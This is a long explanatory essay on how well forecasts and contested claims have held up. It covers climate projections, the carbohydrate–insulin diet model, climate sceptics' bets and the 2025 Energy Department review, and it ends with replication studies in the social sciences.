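A forecast of total sea-level rise can be nearly right even if it underestimates the contribution from ice sheets, because errors in other components can partly offset that one. The same forecasting method may be less accurate when conditions change. In the 1990s scientists knew little about how warm ocean water can melt parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and Greenland's ice has flowed into the sea faster than they foresaw. Since 2005, land ice, including glaciers, has added more to sea level than thermal expansion has. The rate of sea-level rise has also doubled in 30 years, so an error in the ice-sheet term will matter more in 2100 than it did in 2025.

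The IPCC's 2007 report gave no upper bound for sea-level rise because scientists understood ice sheets too poorly, according to GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*. The lack of an upper bound made the report less useful for planning sea walls, but stating one confidently would have been worse.

More recent projections have matched regional observations well. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, removed most of the natural variation from satellite records and found that the observed rise fell within the projections' 90% range over 96% of the ocean's area. Well-calibrated ranges should capture about 90%, so these were if anything a little too wide, though the difference may mean nothing because neighbouring stretches of ocean rise together. The projections tended to overestimate the rise from added water, the opposite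 of the 1996 error.

### Where the warming happens

Regional temperatures vary much more from year to year than the global average. With yearly noise of 0.5°C instead of 0.1°C, the warming trend of 0.02°C a year in the earlier example would take about 31 years instead of 11 to reach two standard errors. Many regional mismatches between models and observations could therefore be due to chance.

The mismatch between models and observations is harder to dismiss in the tropical Pacific. Most models simulate a pattern that resembles El Niño, with extra warming in the east. But Gyuleva and colleagues note that the eastern equatorial Pacific has cooled over recent decades, which looks more like La Niña. Much of the Southern Ocean's surface also cooled for decades after 1979, while most models simulated warming there.

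These errors affect global forecasts too. Warm water in the western Pacific heats the air high above the whole tropics. Over the cooler eastern Pacific, that warm air traps moisture near the surface, where it forms low clouds that reflect sunlight. The observed pattern has therefore probably slowed global warming. If it came from natural variation, it should eventually reverse, and warming would speed up. If the models are wrong about how the Pacific responds to greenhouse gases, the pattern could last much longer, and researchers could no longer rely on those models to infer the transient response from past warming. The record El Niño of 2026 doesn't show which explanation is right, because the mismatch has built up over decades.

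Rainfall is even harder to predict. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so physicists have good reason to expect heavier downpours, and measurements show them. But winds determine where the rain falls, and models give different projections of how winds will change. In East Africa the March-to-May rains declined from the 1980s to the late 2000s, although most models projected a wetter region. The rains have partly recovered since, so natural variation may explain some of the error, but a Kenyan farmer who relied on those projections would have planned for wetter seasons during twenty years of decline.

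### The record heat of 2023

In December 2022 the UK's Met Office forecast that 2023 would be about 1.20°C warmer than pre-industrial times, with a range of 1.08 to 1.32°C. It was about 1.45°C warmer. The error of about 0.25°C was roughly twice the distance from the central forecast to the top of the range, which is large for a forecast only a year ahead.

An El Niño that developed during 2023 explains part of the heat. Boardman and colleagues also point to falling aerosol pollution, for example from the limits on sulphur in ship fuel that took effect in 2020. The planet has also been absorbing more energy. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* puts the gap between incoming and outgoing energy at 0.79 W/m² for 2006 to 2018 and 1.12 W/m² for 2013 to 2025. Those periods overlap by six years, so the real increase is probably larger than the difference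 between these figures.

According to the science magazine Eos, Mauritsen and colleagues (2025) found that Earth's energy imbalance had grown to almost double what models predicted, probably because the planet now reflects less sunlight. They suggest that the models may have misrepresented aerosols or the pattern of sea-surface temperatures.

Most researchers now favour some combination of these causes but disagree about the proportions, which matter for forecasts. Heat from an El Niño fades within a year or two. Cleaner air causes lasting warming, but each tonne of pollution removed adds to it only once. If clouds are disappearing because the planet is warming, λ is lower than scientists thought and every future tonne of carbon dioxide will cause more warming than they expected.

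The hot years have changed long-term estimates only slightly so far. Boardman and colleagues' estimate of 1.81°C is about 0.1°C higher than the same method gives with data up to 2019. Aris reports that Steven Sherwood, a climate scientist at the University of New South Wales, expects the recent heat to raise estimates whatever method researchers use.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

RCP8.5, published in 2011, was the highest of four standard emissions scenarios and is named for its forcing of 8.5 W/m² by 2100. Many scientists and journalists described it as "business as usual". According to an essay critical of RCP8.5 in the magazine Asterisk, the scenario assumes a sixfold increase in coal use per person by 2100, and thousands of papers a year rely on it.

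In 2026 the scientists who design these scenarios published a new set without anything so high. They judged that the old high emissions "have become implausible", given cheap renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|
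| RCP8.5 | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5, its successor | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| New "high": governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| New "medium": policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| New "very low" | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The climate model is the same throughout, so the central estimates differ only because of assumptions about what people will do. The range within each row comes from uncertainty about physics. None of the fall from 4.6°C to 2.9°C comes from a change in the physics, so it doesn't show that scientists had exaggerated the effect of carbon dioxide. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the fall to real progress in cutting emissions and the other 1°C to the old scenario never having been particularly likely.

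RCP8.5 has defenders. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, and an extreme scenario is useful in experiments because a strong response is easier to distinguish from natural variation. In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and colleagues argued that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%, but this is a weak test because the scenarios had barely diverged by then. A better defence is that very high warming remains possible with lower emissions. Hausfather gives the medium scenario a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150, so research on a world that hot is still useful.

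These are good reasons to study RCP8.5 as a stress test, but they don't justify calling it "business as usual". That phrase led readers to mistake a projection for a forecast of nearly 5°C of warming if governments did nothing more. The scenario designers attach no probabilities to their scenarios, old or new, so nobody can check their calibration. They do warn that the medium scenario is not a "most likely" one, but people will probably ignore such a warning again.

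The low scenarios were also wrong. In SSP1-1.9, the most optimistic of the previous set, emissions fell rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. It allowed about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, while its replacement allows 310 billion.

Uncertainty about what people will do cannot be fully separated from uncertainty about physics. Most earlier model runs started from fixed concentrations of carbon dioxide, which left out uncertainty about how much of each year's emissions forests and oceans will absorb. Models that can simulate this absorption will now start from emissions, so their projections will include that uncertainty. Errors in the physics could also offset some of the good news about emissions. If Gyuleva and colleagues are right that a given path of emissions will cause about 25% more warming than expected, then even if every forecast about coal is correct,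 policies expected to lead to 2.6°C of warming would lead to about 3.25°C.

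## Critics who made testable claims: low-carbohydrate diets and climate doubt

Nutrition researchers have made many failed predictions, and climate scientists have made some. Critics are often right to point this out. But a critic who offers a rival theory also makes predictions, and we can check those predictions the same way.

The critics here are not a random sample. Most critics never make a claim precise enough to check, and those who do tend to be unusually confident. Some of these cases are also famous because journalists like a story about a sceptic who changed his mind or lost a large bet. The cases show what happened when someone tested particular claims, but we can't use them to estimate how often critics are right.

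The science writer Tom Chivers also warns against judging climate doubters by those whose claims are easiest to refute. He argues that few people deny that greenhouse gases are warming the planet. Many more accept the warming but would rather adapt to it than cut emissions quickly, and temperature measurements can't settle that disagreement.

### The carbohydrate–insulin model

Most obesity researchers think people gain fat when they eat more energy than they burn, whichever foods supply it. Proponents of the carbohydrate–insulin model blame carbohydrates, especially sugar and refined grains. Eating them raises insulin, a hormone that makes fat cells store fat. Hall (2019) explains in *Mystery or method?* that, under the model, high insulin traps fat in those cells and leaves less fuel in the blood for the rest of the body. The person would then get hungrier and burn less energy, as if starving.

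If this is right, someone who replaces carbohydrate with fat, while keeping protein and calories the same, should burn more energy and lose body fat. The conventional theory predicts almost no change.

The size of the predicted effect is less clear. Hall, Guo and Speakman (2019), in *Do low-carbohydrate diets increase energy expenditure?*, cite a claim of 400 to 600 kilocalories (kcal) a day, about a fifth of what a typical adult burns. Ludwig, Lakin and colleagues (2019), in *Scientific discourse in the era of open science*, reply that the people who suggested this figure had called it a hypothesis and based it on extreme assumptions. Ludwig's group considers about 200 kcal realistic. David Ludwig, of Boston Children's Hospital, is the model's best-known scientific defender, so his figure is the fairer one to test. It is harder to distinguish from zero, however, because it is smaller.

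Unusually for a critic, the journalist Gary Taubes, who had popularised the model, raised money to test it. According to Scientific American's *Journalist Gary Taubes Raises Bucks to Disprove His Diet Theory*, the financier John Arnold contacted him after hearing him on the radio. In 2012 Taubes and the physician Peter Attia launched the Nutrition Science Initiative. Guyenet writes in *Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI) in retrospect* that its staff believed strongly in the model and expected the experiments to confirm it. The Initiative nevertheless paid scientists who doubted the model, including Kevin Hall of the US National Institutes of Health. Taubes (2021) wrote that it had funded four projects by the time it closed at the end of 2021, and that all four were published in leading journals.

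Three of the studies bear directly on the model. Hall, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported a hospital-ward experiment in *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet*. Christopher Gardner of Stanford, who later served on the dietary guidelines committee, led a trial called DIETFITS. Ebbeling, Feldman and colleagues (2018) reported the third study in *Effects of a low carbohydrate diet on energy expenditure*.

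| | Hall and colleagues, 2016 | DIETFITS, 2018 | Ebbeling and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 overweight or obese men | 609 overweight or obese adults | 164 adults who had just lost about 12% of their weight |
| Design | Four weeks on each diet, in the same order for everyone | Random assignment to one of two diets for 12 months | Random assignment to one of three diets for 20 weeks |
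| Energy from carbohydrate | 50%, then 5% | 48% or 30% by the end | 60%, 40% or 20% |
| Result for less carbohydrate | 57 or 151 kcal a day more energy burned, depending on the method; fat loss slowed | 0.7 kg more weight lost (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.6) | 209 kcal a day more energy burned, 20% against 60% (91 to 326) |

### Seventeen men on a ward

Hall and colleagues kept the men in metabolic wards, where staff controlled everything they ate. Each man spent two days a week in a sealed chamber that measured the gases he breathed, and the team used these measurements to calculate how much energy he burned. On the low-carbohydrate diet, the men burned 57 kcal more a day in the chamber, less than the energy in a slice of bread.

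Doubly labelled water, the method used to check people's food reports in the salt research, gave an increase of 151 kcal during the last two weeks of each diet. Its standard error was 63 kcal, so chance could explain the gap between the two methods. The men could also move around more outside the chamber.

The men lost fat throughout the study, but they lost it more slowly after giving up carbohydrate, when the model predicts faster loss. Hall and colleagues concluded that the extra energy burned was close to the smallest amount their equipment could detect. According to Ludwig and colleagues, Hall said elsewhere that results like these "falsify" the model.

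Ludwig and colleagues reject that conclusion because this was a pilot study without random assignment. All the men ate the high-carbohydrate diet first, and they were eating about 300 kcal a day less than they burned. People burn less energy as they lose weight, so the men would have burned less on the later diet for that reason alone. Ludwig and colleagues cite a reanalysis that puts the real increase at about 250 kcal.

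The objection is fair, because a study in which every participant follows the diets in the same order can't separate the effect of the diet from the effect of time, and 17 men are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But the result is hard to reconcile with an increase of 400 to 600 kcal, and it doesn't support the prediction of faster fat loss.

### Two randomised trials

DIETFITS tested whether low-carbohydrate advice helps people lose weight in ordinary life. *Proteomic profiles before and during weight loss* reports that participants attended 22 group sessions. They had no calorie limit, but for eight weeks they cut either fat or carbohydrate to 20 g a day, then added it back until they reached a level they thought they could keep up.

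After a year in DIETFITS, the low-carbohydrate group had lost 6.0 kg and the low-fat group 5.3 kg, and the difference was not significant. Smaller studies had suggested that people who produce a lot of insulin do better on less carbohydrate, which would fit the model. The review *Beyond Calories* reports that DIETFITS found no sign of this (p = 0.47), and that people did no better on a diet that supposedly suited their genes (p = 0.20).

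We can compare this with Ludwig's version of the model. In the trial by Ebbeling and colleagues, which Ludwig helped to lead, people burned about 52 kcal a day more for every 10-percentage-point drop in the share of their energy that came from carbohydrate. That share differed by 18 points between the DIETFITS groups, which would mean a difference of about 94 kcal a day. By a rule of thumb that Hall and others published in *The Lancet* in 2011, a lasting change of 24 kcal a day eventually changes a person's weight by 1 kg, with about half of the change in the first year. The low-carbohydrate group should therefore have lost about 2 kg more than the low-fat group in the first year, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is 1.6 kg.

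This is only a rough test, because the participants reported their own diets and could have eaten more to make up for the energy they burned. But the model predicts less hunger on a low-carbohydrate diet, so its defenders can't easily use extra eating to explain the result.

A better reply from supporters of the model is that both groups had been told to avoid sugar and refined grains. The review *Should carbohydrate-modified diets be the first option for weight loss* reports that secondary analyses pooled the two groups and found that people who cut sugar and fast-digesting carbohydrate lost more weight, while the change in total fat intake did not predict weight loss. But these analyses compare people who chose how far to change their diets. Someone who gives up sugar completely is probably following the rest of the advice too, so this is the same confounding that misled researchers about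 vitamins.

Ebbeling and colleagues got the result the model predicts. They put people on a diet until they had lost about 12% of their weight, then randomly assigned them to a high-, moderate- or low-carbohydrate diet and adjusted their calories to keep their weight steady. The low-carbohydrate group burned 209 kcal a day more than the high-carbohydrate group. That difference is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Among people whose insulin secretion had been highest before they lost weight, the difference was 308 kcal.

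Critics have mostly attacked the measurements. The doubly labelled water method estimates how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and researchers then convert that into energy use. Fat yields about a third more energy than carbohydrate per litre of carbon dioxide, so they need to know what mixture the person was burning. An error of 0.01 in the ratio of carbon dioxide produced to oxygen used changes the estimate by about 1%, or 25 to 30 kcal a day. The assumed ratios in the two groups would have to be wrong by about 0.07 relative to each other to produce the whole difference of 209 kcal. That is a large error, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result, but a smaller one could easily account for part of it.

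The result also depends on the choice of baseline. The original plan was to compare each person's energy use with its level before the weight loss, but the published analysis used the level after it. Hall and a colleague found no significant effect using the original baseline. Ludwig and Ebbeling answered that they had settled the final plan before they knew the results, and that the earlier baseline mixes the effect of the test diets with that of losing weight. Their baseline is the more natural one, because the trial assigned people to diets after they had lost the weight. Still, the finding needs replication because it isn't significant under the original plan.

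### Later evidence on carbohydrates

In 2021 Ludwig and colleagues pooled 29 feeding studies. In studies shorter than two and a half weeks, people burned about 50 kcal a day less on low-carbohydrate diets, while in longer ones they burned about 135 kcal more. Ludwig attributes the difference to the body taking a few weeks to adapt. That is plausible, but only a few long studies exist, and the team divided the studies by length after their results had been published.

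The same year, Hall reported an inpatient trial that tested the model's prediction about hunger. Twenty people spent two weeks on a plant-based diet low in fat and high in carbohydrate, and two weeks on an animal-based, low-carbohydrate diet, in random order. They could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 690 kcal a day less on the low-fat diet, although it raised their insulin much more. Two weeks may be too short for people to adapt, and the diets differed in more than carbohydrate. Still, if insulin were the main cause of hunger, people should not have eaten so much less on the diet that raised it more.

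*The Personalized Nutrition Study (POINTS)* again found that matching diets to genes made no significant difference, this time in 122 people over 12 weeks. *The carbohydrate-insulin model does not explain the impact of varying dietary macronutrients* found that more carbohydrate neither increased food intake nor reduced energy use in mice, though people may respond differently.

Studies have not found the large metabolic advantage that some proponents of low-carbohydrate diets suggested. A smaller one, of perhaps 50 to 200 kcal a day, remains possible. These diets work about as well as low-fat ones for weight loss, so the critics were right that people don't need to avoid fat to lose weight.

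### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the temperature records that climate scientists relied on. Cities are warmer than the countryside and had grown up around many weather stations, and other stations were badly sited. Muller also worried that earlier researchers had used only a small fraction of the available stations, and that their adjustments to the readings had introduced bias.

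He and his daughter Elizabeth founded the Berkeley Earth project to find out. Its funders included the conservative Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, which gave $150,000, according to Common Dreams (2012). The team gathered 1.6 billion temperature reports from the previous 200 years (Live Science, *Former Global Warming Skeptic Makes a 'Total Turnaround'*).

If a station moves from a valley to a hilltop, its readings might suddenly drop by 1°C. Other groups would estimate the size of the drop and correct for it. Berkeley Earth's program instead split the record at the drop and treated the two parts as separate stations, so the drop did not count as cooling. The team also repeated the analysis using only rural stations, and analysed good and poor stations separately.

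In October 2011 Muller wrote in *The Wall Street Journal*, "You should not be a skeptic, at least not ..." (quoted in KCRW's *Climate change skeptics talking points melt away*). In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (2012), he reported that land had warmed by about 1.4°C in 250 years and that earlier estimates of the warming rate had been correct. He now thought humans were "almost entirely the cause".

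The evidence for the warming was much stronger than Muller's evidence for its cause. His team compared the shape of the temperature curve with carbon dioxide levels, solar activity, world population and several simple mathematical curves, and found that carbon dioxide fitted best. Many things have risen since the industrial revolution, so a good match between two rising curves is weak evidence that one caused the other without physics that connects them. Muller could rely on that physics because other scientists had already worked it out.

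He also forecast that land would warm by about another 0.8°C in 50 years if warming continued at a steady pace, though this could take less than 20 years if China's coal use kept growing rapidly. The steady pace is about 0.17°C a decade. The whole globe has warmed more than twice as fast since 2011, and land usually warms faster than the oceans. The recent trend is probably faster than the long-term rate, but so far his central forecast looks too low.

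In June 2012 Muller still doubted the link between climate change and severe weather, according to KQED's *Richard Muller*. The World Meteorological Organization now combines his project's temperature record with seven others.

### The Alabama satellite record

John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville built the first satellite record of global temperature. The satellites detect microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air, and these microwaves get stronger as the air warms. In 1990 Christy and Spencer reported that the first ten years showed no clear trend. Ten years is too short to detect warming reliably, but the record still showed little or no warming through the mid-1990s, and critics of climate science often cited it.

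Two of the reasons were errors in the calculation. Thin air drags on satellites, so they slowly lose height and measure the Earth at slightly different angles. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that this had created false cooling in the estimates for the lower atmosphere. Their correction changed the 1979–1995 trend from −0.05°C to +0.07°C a decade.

The time of day at which a satellite passes over a given place also drifts. A satellite that first passes at two in the afternoon may pass at four a few years later, when the air has a different temperature, and the analyst has to remove that difference. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that the Alabama team had applied this correction in the wrong direction in the tropics. Christy and Spencer accepted the finding, and their estimated warming trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12°C a decade.

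Unlike some other revisions, a new version of the record in 2015 lowered the trend, from 0.14 to 0.11°C a decade. With another decade of data, the trend has risen to about 0.16°C, which is still less than at the surface.

Christy and Spencer were right that satellites offered a useful independent check. But converting microwave readings into a temperature trend takes many adjustments, and a small mistake in one of them produced an error as large as the trend they were trying to measure. Critics who distrusted thermometer readings because they were adjusted had less reason than they thought to prefer the satellites.

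### Forecasts of cooling

A few critics have published their own forecasts. The geologist Don Easterbrook predicted about three decades of cooling from around 2007, based on cycles in the Pacific. In 2011 the Australian researcher John McLean said that year was likely to be the coolest since 1956 or earlier. The Russian astronomer Habibullo Abdussamatov expected a weakening sun to start a new Little Ice Age in about 2014. All three were badly wrong. The 11 warmest years on record are 2015 to 2025.

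Mainstream scientists have made this mistake too. In 2008 the climate modeller Noel Keenlyside and his colleagues forecast that natural changes in the Atlantic would temporarily halt warming. RealClimate's contributors offered them a bet, which they did not accept. The forecasts covered two overlapping periods that ended in 2010 and 2015, and the predicted cooling did not occur.

Bets are useful because they force both sides to agree in advance on the data, the dates and what counts as winning. They also reveal something about how confident people are. The British climate modeller James Annan said that the meteorologist Richard Lindzen, a prominent sceptic, wanted odds of 50 to 1. According to *Climate bets* (2018), Annan would have paid $10,000 if temperatures fell and received only $200 if they rose. Anyone in Lindzen's position would make money on average as long as the chance of cooling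 was above

200 / (200 + 10,000) ≈ 2%

Lindzen may have been bargaining, so we can't conclude that he thought cooling was only 2% likely. But he apparently wasn't willing to bet at even odds.

Annan failed to agree terms with seven people before Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, solar physicists in Irkutsk, accepted a bet in 2005. They bet him $10,000 at even odds that 2012 to 2017 would be cooler than 1998 to 2003, because they expected the sun to become less active. Both sides agreed to settle the bet using the US National Climatic Data Center's figures, as DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) reports.

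Annan won easily, even though the first period began with the exceptionally hot El Niño year of 1998. The physicists were right about the sun, which had its weakest cycle in about a century, but the world warmed anyway. An unexpectedly active sun therefore can't explain their error. By late 2018 the physicists had not paid. According to Annan, in E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet for $100,000.

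The economist Chris Hope and Annan also bet two sceptics that 2015 would be hotter than 2008. Hope's share of the winnings was £1,334, according to *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* (dana1981, 2016). This bet was much easier to win, because a La Niña had made 2008 unusually cool.

In 2007, the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong proposed a $10,000 bet to Al Gore on temperatures from 2008 to 2017. Armstrong would bet on no change, and Gore on warming at 3°C a century. Gore declined. Armstrong later said that Gore would have lost, while Daily Kos' *Al Gore would have WON global warming bet math says* claims the opposite. The two forecasts differ by only 0.15°C on average over those ten years, so one strong El Niño or the choice of starting value could decide the winner, and either result would be little evidence about the long-term trend.

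Doubters have won bets when they disputed a more specific claim. William Connolley, a climate modeller, repeatedly bet against people who predicted an imminent collapse of Arctic sea ice. According to RealClimate, he mostly won by assuming that summer ice would keep shrinking along its existing trend. He accepted that the ice was melting but thought some people had exaggerated how fast.

### The Energy Department's critical review

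On 29 July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen five well-known critics to write it: Christy and Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick.

The review accepts that people are warming the planet, and *Some Positive Things in that DOE Climate Report* (2025) expresses surprise at this. The review argues that climate models generally project too much warming and that impact researchers rely on exaggerated emissions scenarios. It reports no long-term trend in most kinds of extreme weather in the United States and no obvious acceleration of sea-level rise at American tide gauges. It stresses that carbon dioxide helps plants grow and suggests that warming may do less economic damage than people commonly believe.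 It also says that the direct effect of American climate policy on global climate would be too small to detect.

More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers, published a response to the review of about 450 pages on 2 September. Dessler (2026), in *The Fix Is Still In*, says they found selective quotation, missing evidence and simple errors. Carbon Brief (2025) asked scientists to check the review line by line, and found that almost 10% of its 350 references were to its writers' own work.

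Reviewers did accept some of the review's claims. The Environmental Protection Network's *Suggestions for DOE Report Commenters* (2025), written for critics of the review, says that it makes many correct points and that climate science has many remaining uncertainties, but that scientists already recognise them. The review's complaint about emissions scenarios has held up best. In 2026, the scientists who design the scenarios dropped emissions as high as RCP8.5, though many researchers had criticised its use long before the review.

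The claim that climate models run too hot is partly right. Skeptical Science's *Koonin providing clarity on climate?* agrees that some do, but points out that researchers can correct for this. The models from about 2004 and 2011 have recently run too cool, so running hot is not a general fault.

The treatment of extreme weather fared worse. According to Skeptical Science, its central flaw is confusing the detection of a trend with its emergence. Scientists detect a trend when they can distinguish it statistically from chance. The trend emerges when it has moved conditions outside their earlier range, which usually takes longer in noisy records.

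A trend can become detectable decades before it emerges. In the earlier example, a region warms by 0.02°C a year with yearly noise of 0.5°C. The trend takes about 31 years to detect but 50 to emerge, which happens when the region's average has shifted by two standard deviations, or 1°C. If the noise is 1°C, the trend takes about 49 years to detect and 100 to emerge. Someone who reads "has not emerged" as "no trend" will therefore miss real changes for decades, especially in variable weather such as heavy rain.

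Defenders of the review have a reasonable point about hurricanes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Part 2 Hiding the Endangerment Finding’s Systemic Biases* argues that short records and large natural variation make it hard to detect whether hurricanes are becoming more destructive. The IPCC is also cautious about long-term trends in hurricane numbers. But the hurricane scientist Kerry Emanuel complained that the review left out evidence that hurricanes are dropping more rain. Physicists expect hurricane rain, like other downpours, to get heavier regardless of how many storms form.

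The section on plants has a similar weakness. Carbon dioxide does promote plant growth, and satellites show that much of the planet has become greener. However, one anonymous scientist told Carbon Brief that the review cites a study that attributed greening in the Arctic mainly to warming, so the study doesn't support the review's claim about carbon dioxide.

On 17 September 2025, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own assessment of the "endangerment finding", the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The Academies concluded that the finding was accurate and that the evidence had since become stronger. They called the evidence of current and future harm "beyond scientific dispute". This is a stronger claim than saying that the planet is warming. It leaves open how large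 each harm will be, but it contradicts the general impression the review gives.

### The authors' replies

The authors told Nature that they were committed to a transparent, fact-based dialogue. Eight of the Energy Department's own scientists had criticised a draft, according to E&E News' *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*. McKitrick said the authors had gone through the comments carefully and revised the draft. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, discussed the more than 2,300 public comments and Dessler's response. Dessler found her reply more generous than he had expected, but objected that the authors would decide for themselves which criticisms mattered. A journal editor makes authors answer each reviewer, and the IPCC appoints review editors to do the same.

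Dessler is hardly neutral, since he calls the review propaganda, but his procedural point is good because people are poor judges of criticism of their own work. In November 2026 he wrote that one of the review's authors had told him about a revised version that responds to the criticisms. A point-by-point reply would let outsiders check whether it does.

In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, alleging that Wright had secretly assembled a group with "only one point of view" (Michigan Public, 2025). The department disbanded the group in September. McKitrick (2026) says in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report* that the suit led to the suspension of the group's work. A federal court later found that the group had violated transparency laws, according to a court motion that Menton (2026) quotes in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding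 Litigation*. The ruling concerns how the department set up the group, so it doesn't show that any of the group's scientific claims are false.

### The 2026 repeal

The EPA had cited the review when it proposed repealing the endangerment finding. It completed the repeal in February 2026, but said in the final rule that it was not relying on the review. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not give it the power to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles in order to address climate change. It also argued that regulating them would be "futile" because the effect on global climate would be so small.

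The futility argument has the same gap as the review's claim about undetectable effects. A benefit can be hard to detect because the climate is noisy, yet still prevent enough damage to be worth its cost. Likewise, if eating ham every day gave seven more people in 1,000 bowel cancer, the harm would be real even though only a very large study could detect it.

States, cities and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In July many of them asked the court to pause the case, because the EPA had replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule without letting the public comment on the new one. Menton, who supports the repeal, calls that reason trivial and suspects the challengers of trying to delay a decision until a new president takes office. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according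 to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a site run by climate sceptics.

In September the government was planning to amend the Fifth National Climate Assessment, the main federal report on how climate change affects the country. Experts questioned the plan's objectivity in Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government’s plan* (2026). That month the EPA also moved to undo more greenhouse gas rules, which could let it abandon climate regulation altogether if the courts agree, according to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*. The EPA no longer relies on the five authors' review, so the judges could rule on the repeal without deciding whether any of the review's scientific claims are right.

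## Can anyone predict which published findings will hold up?

To measure how well people can predict which findings will hold up, researchers need a large sample of claims, a forecast for each and then a new test of each. This is hard to do in nutrition and climate science, where one test can take decades. The best evidence comes from the social and behavioural sciences, because psychologists and economists can often repeat an experiment within months.

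### Repeating 164 papers

The largest project of this kind is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its researchers took claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They made 1,500 of these papers eligible for replication, a test of the same question on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the 164 papers for which teams completed replications.

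SCORE chose the 1,500 papers at random, but teams chose the 164 from studies that they had the time, money and skills to repeat. Psychology's share rose from about 24% of the 1,500 papers to 35% of the 164. Studies that take more time, money or skill to repeat may replicate more or less often than others, and we can't tell which from SCORE.

By the most common standard, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. Of the papers, 49% met it (95% confidence interval 44% to 55%). Replications of another 40% found no significant effect, and replications of about 10% found a significant effect with an opposing pattern. If every original claim had been false, chance would have produced a significant opposite effect only about 2.5% of the time, so some effects probably reverse from one setting to another.

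Effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues measured them as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The median was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so a typical finding explained about 6% of the variation in the original studies and 1% in the replications.

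Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but only 13 of the papers were about education. Chance could easily produce differences of that size, so a reader can't judge a claim by its discipline.

### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other definitions of a successful replication, and the replication rates ranged from 29% to 75%. In an invented example of how the definitions can conflict, an original study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.30, and a replication with 700 people finds 0.15.

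| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the replication significant in the same direction? | Its confidence interval, 0.08 to 0.22, excludes 0 | Success |
| Is the replication's effect inside the original's interval? | 0.15 lies between 0.11 and 0.47 | Success |
| Is the original's effect inside the replication's interval? | 0.30 lies above 0.22 | Failure |

The test in the bottom row gave SCORE's lowest rate, 29%. It is demanding because a large replication has a narrow interval, and a replication that finds a bigger effect than the original also fails. The highest rate, 75%, came from pooling each original study with its replication and checking whether the combined result was significant. This counts the original study as evidence for itself, which is reasonable only if nobody selected it for being positive. The 49% is more useful to someone who wants to know whether an effect exists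 at all, and the 29% to someone who plans to rely on its published size.

A finding can also change when other researchers reanalyze the same data. Balazs Aczel and colleagues, another SCORE team, gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. The analysts agreed much more often about the direction of an effect than about its size: 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no clear effect, and 2% found the opposite effect. The specification curve for red meat showed a similar spread.

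Even repeating the original analysis was often impossible, because data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers gave at least approximately the same result. Language models can now do some of this checking. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had such models reanalyse 180 published studies. They recommend using the models for systematic audits, but not as a replacement for expert judgement.

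An easy check of this kind doesn't seem to be a shortcut to predicting replication, because the SCORE measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

### Why a failed replication doesn't refute the original

A replication can fail because of bad luck, a mistake or a difference from the original study that nobody thought important. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that showed Americans material about President Obama. A team repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the original effect occurred.

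A replication can fail by chance even when the effect is real, especially if the original study exaggerated its size. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but that chance drops quickly if the true effect is smaller. Suppose a replication has a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. Its expected result is then about 4.6 standard errors from zero. If the true correlation is only 0.10, the expected result is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the chance of a significant result falls to about 45%, so more than half of such replications would fail.

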